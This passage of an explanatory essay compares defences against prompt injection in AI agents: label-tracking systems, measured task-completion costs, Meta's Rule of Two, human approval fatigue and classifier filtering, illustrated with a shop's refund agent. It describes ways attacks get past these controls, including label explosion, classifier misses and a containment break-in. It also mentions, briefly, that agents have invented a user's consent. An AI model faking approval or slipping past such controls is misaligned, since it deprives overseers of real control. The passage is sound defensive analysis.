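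Kim and colleagues extended label tracking to the command line, where a single command can read many files and contact many servers. Their system, FLOWSH, monitors what each command opens and holds back the command's file changes until it has checked the labels. They tested it with GPT-6.2 Sol under the worst-case assumption that an attacker controlled everything the model wrote once injected text reached it. All 51 attack runs succeeded without a defence, while none of the 40 runs with FLOWSH and no human approval did.

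This is a harder test than the one used on Progent, because the attacker didn't need to deceive the model. More persuasive wording would therefore not have helped. But the attacks came from 19 prepared cases, so they don't show whether someone could find a harmful action that the policy allows.

All such systems depend on the first label being correct. If the shop labels its logs as trusted because its own software writes them, a stranger's text in a log line becomes trusted too. Narisetty and colleagues note that if someone forgets to label data, the deployed form of FIDES treats it as trusted.

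Untrusted data can also influence an agent in ways that labels miss, such as through paraphrase, through the agent's decisions or through memory saved in an earlier session. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) describes a tool that looks for this influence. The tool found it more reliably than FIDES across 400 scenarios. But it analyses records after the agent has run, so it can help investigate an action but can't block it.

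### What a false ticket can still obtain

Suppose a customer receives an undamaged $90 coffee grinder and files a ticket saying it arrived broken. The agent believes the ticket and requests a $90 refund. The token covers this customer's account, the order is real, and the day's total is within the $100 limit. The refund would also pass a rule that capped refunds at the price of the order, though that rule would stop someone from claiming $90 for a $60 kettle. A plan made before the agent read the ticket would probably include a refund step, since refunds are part of handling complaints.

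Label tracking marks the reason for the refund as untrusted, but it does the same for nearly every refund, because customers are the ones who report broken goods. Requiring a trusted reason would block honest customers too, while accepting tickets as reasons would let the dishonest customer collect a refund. The software can establish who made a claim, but the shop needs other evidence, such as the returned grinder, to establish whether the claim is true.

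Enforced limits do restrict how much the shop can lose. One account can get at most $100 a day through false claims, however persuasive its tickets are. A fraudster with 50 accounts could still collect $4,500 in a day with $90 claims, so the shop might also want a daily cap across all customers. A human employee could also approve false claims, and shops already accept some fraud so that they can give refunds promptly.

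### The cost in unfinished tasks

Most of these defences make an agent complete fewer tasks. The systems below ran on different models and tasks, so the change within each row is more informative than the differences between rows.

| System and test | Tasks completed without the defence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo, under attack | 84% | 77% |
| AgentSys, AgentDojo, no attack | 63.5% | 64.4% |
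| FIDES, average of four AgentDojo environments, no attack | 84.3% | 50.0% |
| Progent, part of AgentDojo, under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% |
| FLOWSH, office tasks, no human approval | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| FLOWSH, office tasks, perfect human approval | 96.1% | 88.2% |

Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and FLOWSH took 17% to 34% longer than an agent with unrestricted access.

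Costa and colleagues explain much of the drop in completed tasks by dividing tasks into two kinds. A task is data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls works whatever the data contains, as when an agent forwards the three latest emails to a colleague. It is data-dependent if the right calls vary with the data, as when an agent checks those emails for a meeting request and adds any meeting to the calendar. In AgentDojo, 5% of the office tasks are data-dependent, compared with about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. The ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without checks, and FIDES completed 52.5% with them.

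A better planning model recovers some of the lost performance. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, up from 41% with GPT-4o, because o1 made better use of the hidden variables. But even o1 couldn't complete tasks that the policy forbids.

In the FLOWSH results, the agent working without human approval completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted data with public information, but only 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted data with confidential information. The shop's agent reads strangers' tickets alongside customer records, so nearly all of its work combines untrusted and confidential data.

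Labels also tend to spread. After the agent reads one ticket, everything it writes counts as untrusted, including a note it saves to memory. Any later session that reads the note becomes untrusted too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion": eventually almost every piece of data has every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Some of the spread is unnecessary. For instance, FLOWSH treats a file as read in full even if a command only opens it, and gives everything from a site such as GitHub the same label.

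Researchers are trying to make labels more precise, for example by removing one input and checking whether the agent would still choose the same action. If it would, that input's label might not need to apply to the action. Another approach is to let an authorised person or rule mark selected data as trusted for one purpose, but an attacker can then try to get hostile data marked as trusted.

### The Rule of Two

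Label tracking takes considerable engineering, and many operators want a rule they can apply when they first design an agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers one. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
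- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers any change the agent can make, such as issuing an unauthorised refund, as well as sending data out.

Meta gives examples of each permitted pair. A travel assistant can read the web and know the user's private details if a person confirms every booking. A research assistant can read and contact any website if it runs in a browser without access to the user's accounts. A coding agent can change a company's internal systems if a filter lets it read only text by trusted authors. An agent can also switch pairs partway through a session, for example by researching on the web and permanently losing its outside connection before it opens internal files.

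Willison welcomed Meta's rule but objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that its diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things as safe, although this combination can do harm without any private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and can post to the shop's social media account could publish whatever a commenter planted. He noted that adding an exception for this combination would spoil the rule's simplicity.

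The shop's agent has all three properties. Under Meta's rule, it could draft replies and propose refunds, but a person would have to approve them. Meta warns that a design can follow the rule and still fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it.

### How carefully people review requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

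The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also published the results to support a change in its product. But the results are consistent with its data from real use, which show that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off.

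People seem to review an agent's plans more carefully than its commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to compare with what the user wanted, which may explain the difference. An operator might therefore get better decisions by asking for approval less often and on larger questions.

Data tracking can reduce the number of approval requests. In office tasks, FLOWSH made 1.2 requests per completed task, while an agent that had to ask about every action it couldn't prove safe made 6.7. In 39 of 45 attack runs, FLOWSH's first request concerned the attack itself, so the reviewer had no earlier harmless requests to click through. However, the reviewer in this experiment always decided correctly. Kim and colleagues have not tested whether the information FLOWSH provides would help real people decide.

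Anthropic's alternative replaces most approvals with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Willison accepted that this was better than asking people to click constantly, but noted that the classifier would still have let 11% through. The classifier filters actions and, like other filters, can miss attacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

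A useful approval screen for the shop would show the amount, the order and the customer's past refunds, all from the shop's records. If it showed only the agent's summary of the ticket, the reviewer would rely on the same false claim as the agent. The approval also has to reach the refund service through a channel that the agent can't write to, since agents have invented a user's consent before.

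### Whether useful agents can live with such limits

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that operators should assume the model may misbehave and use other software to contain it, as an operating system does with an unfamiliar program. The paper examines eleven published attacks on real products, and in each one, information reached a place that a proper policy would have kept it from. The paper also argues that this approach has an advantage over training, because removing an action from the permitted list can't make a previously forbidden action possible if the enforcing software works. Training offers no such guarantee, and it made early versions of Claude Opus 5.5 weaker against some injections.

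The main objection to these rules is that people want agents for exactly the combinations they restrict. An assistant that manages an inbox has to read strangers' emails, access its owner's private information and send replies. Meta concedes that some highly sought-after uses won't fit its rule, such as background agents, for which stopping for approval is disruptive or ineffective. Narisetty and colleagues favour outside enforcement, but they consider the deepest open problem in the field to be tasks in which untrusted text must lead to a consequential action. The restrictions also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. If the restrictions are tiresome enough, users turn them off.

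Some critics also doubt that software can contain a very capable agent, and cite the break-in at Hugging Face. The position paper replies that the containment failed because it left open a route that better engineering could have closed. That is true, but operators have to rely on the containment they actually build. If OpenAI overlooked a route through its own package service, a small company will probably overlook some too.

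The two sides disagree less about simple limits than about strict isolation. The position paper supports using robust models alongside enforced rules, and Anthropic combines its classifier with permission rules and optional sandboxing. The shop would lose little by enforcing its refund cap, customer tokens and read-only login in software, since few legitimate tickets require the agent to exceed these limits and staff can handle the rest. But requiring trusted data for every refund would stop the agent from doing most of the work the shop deployed it to do.
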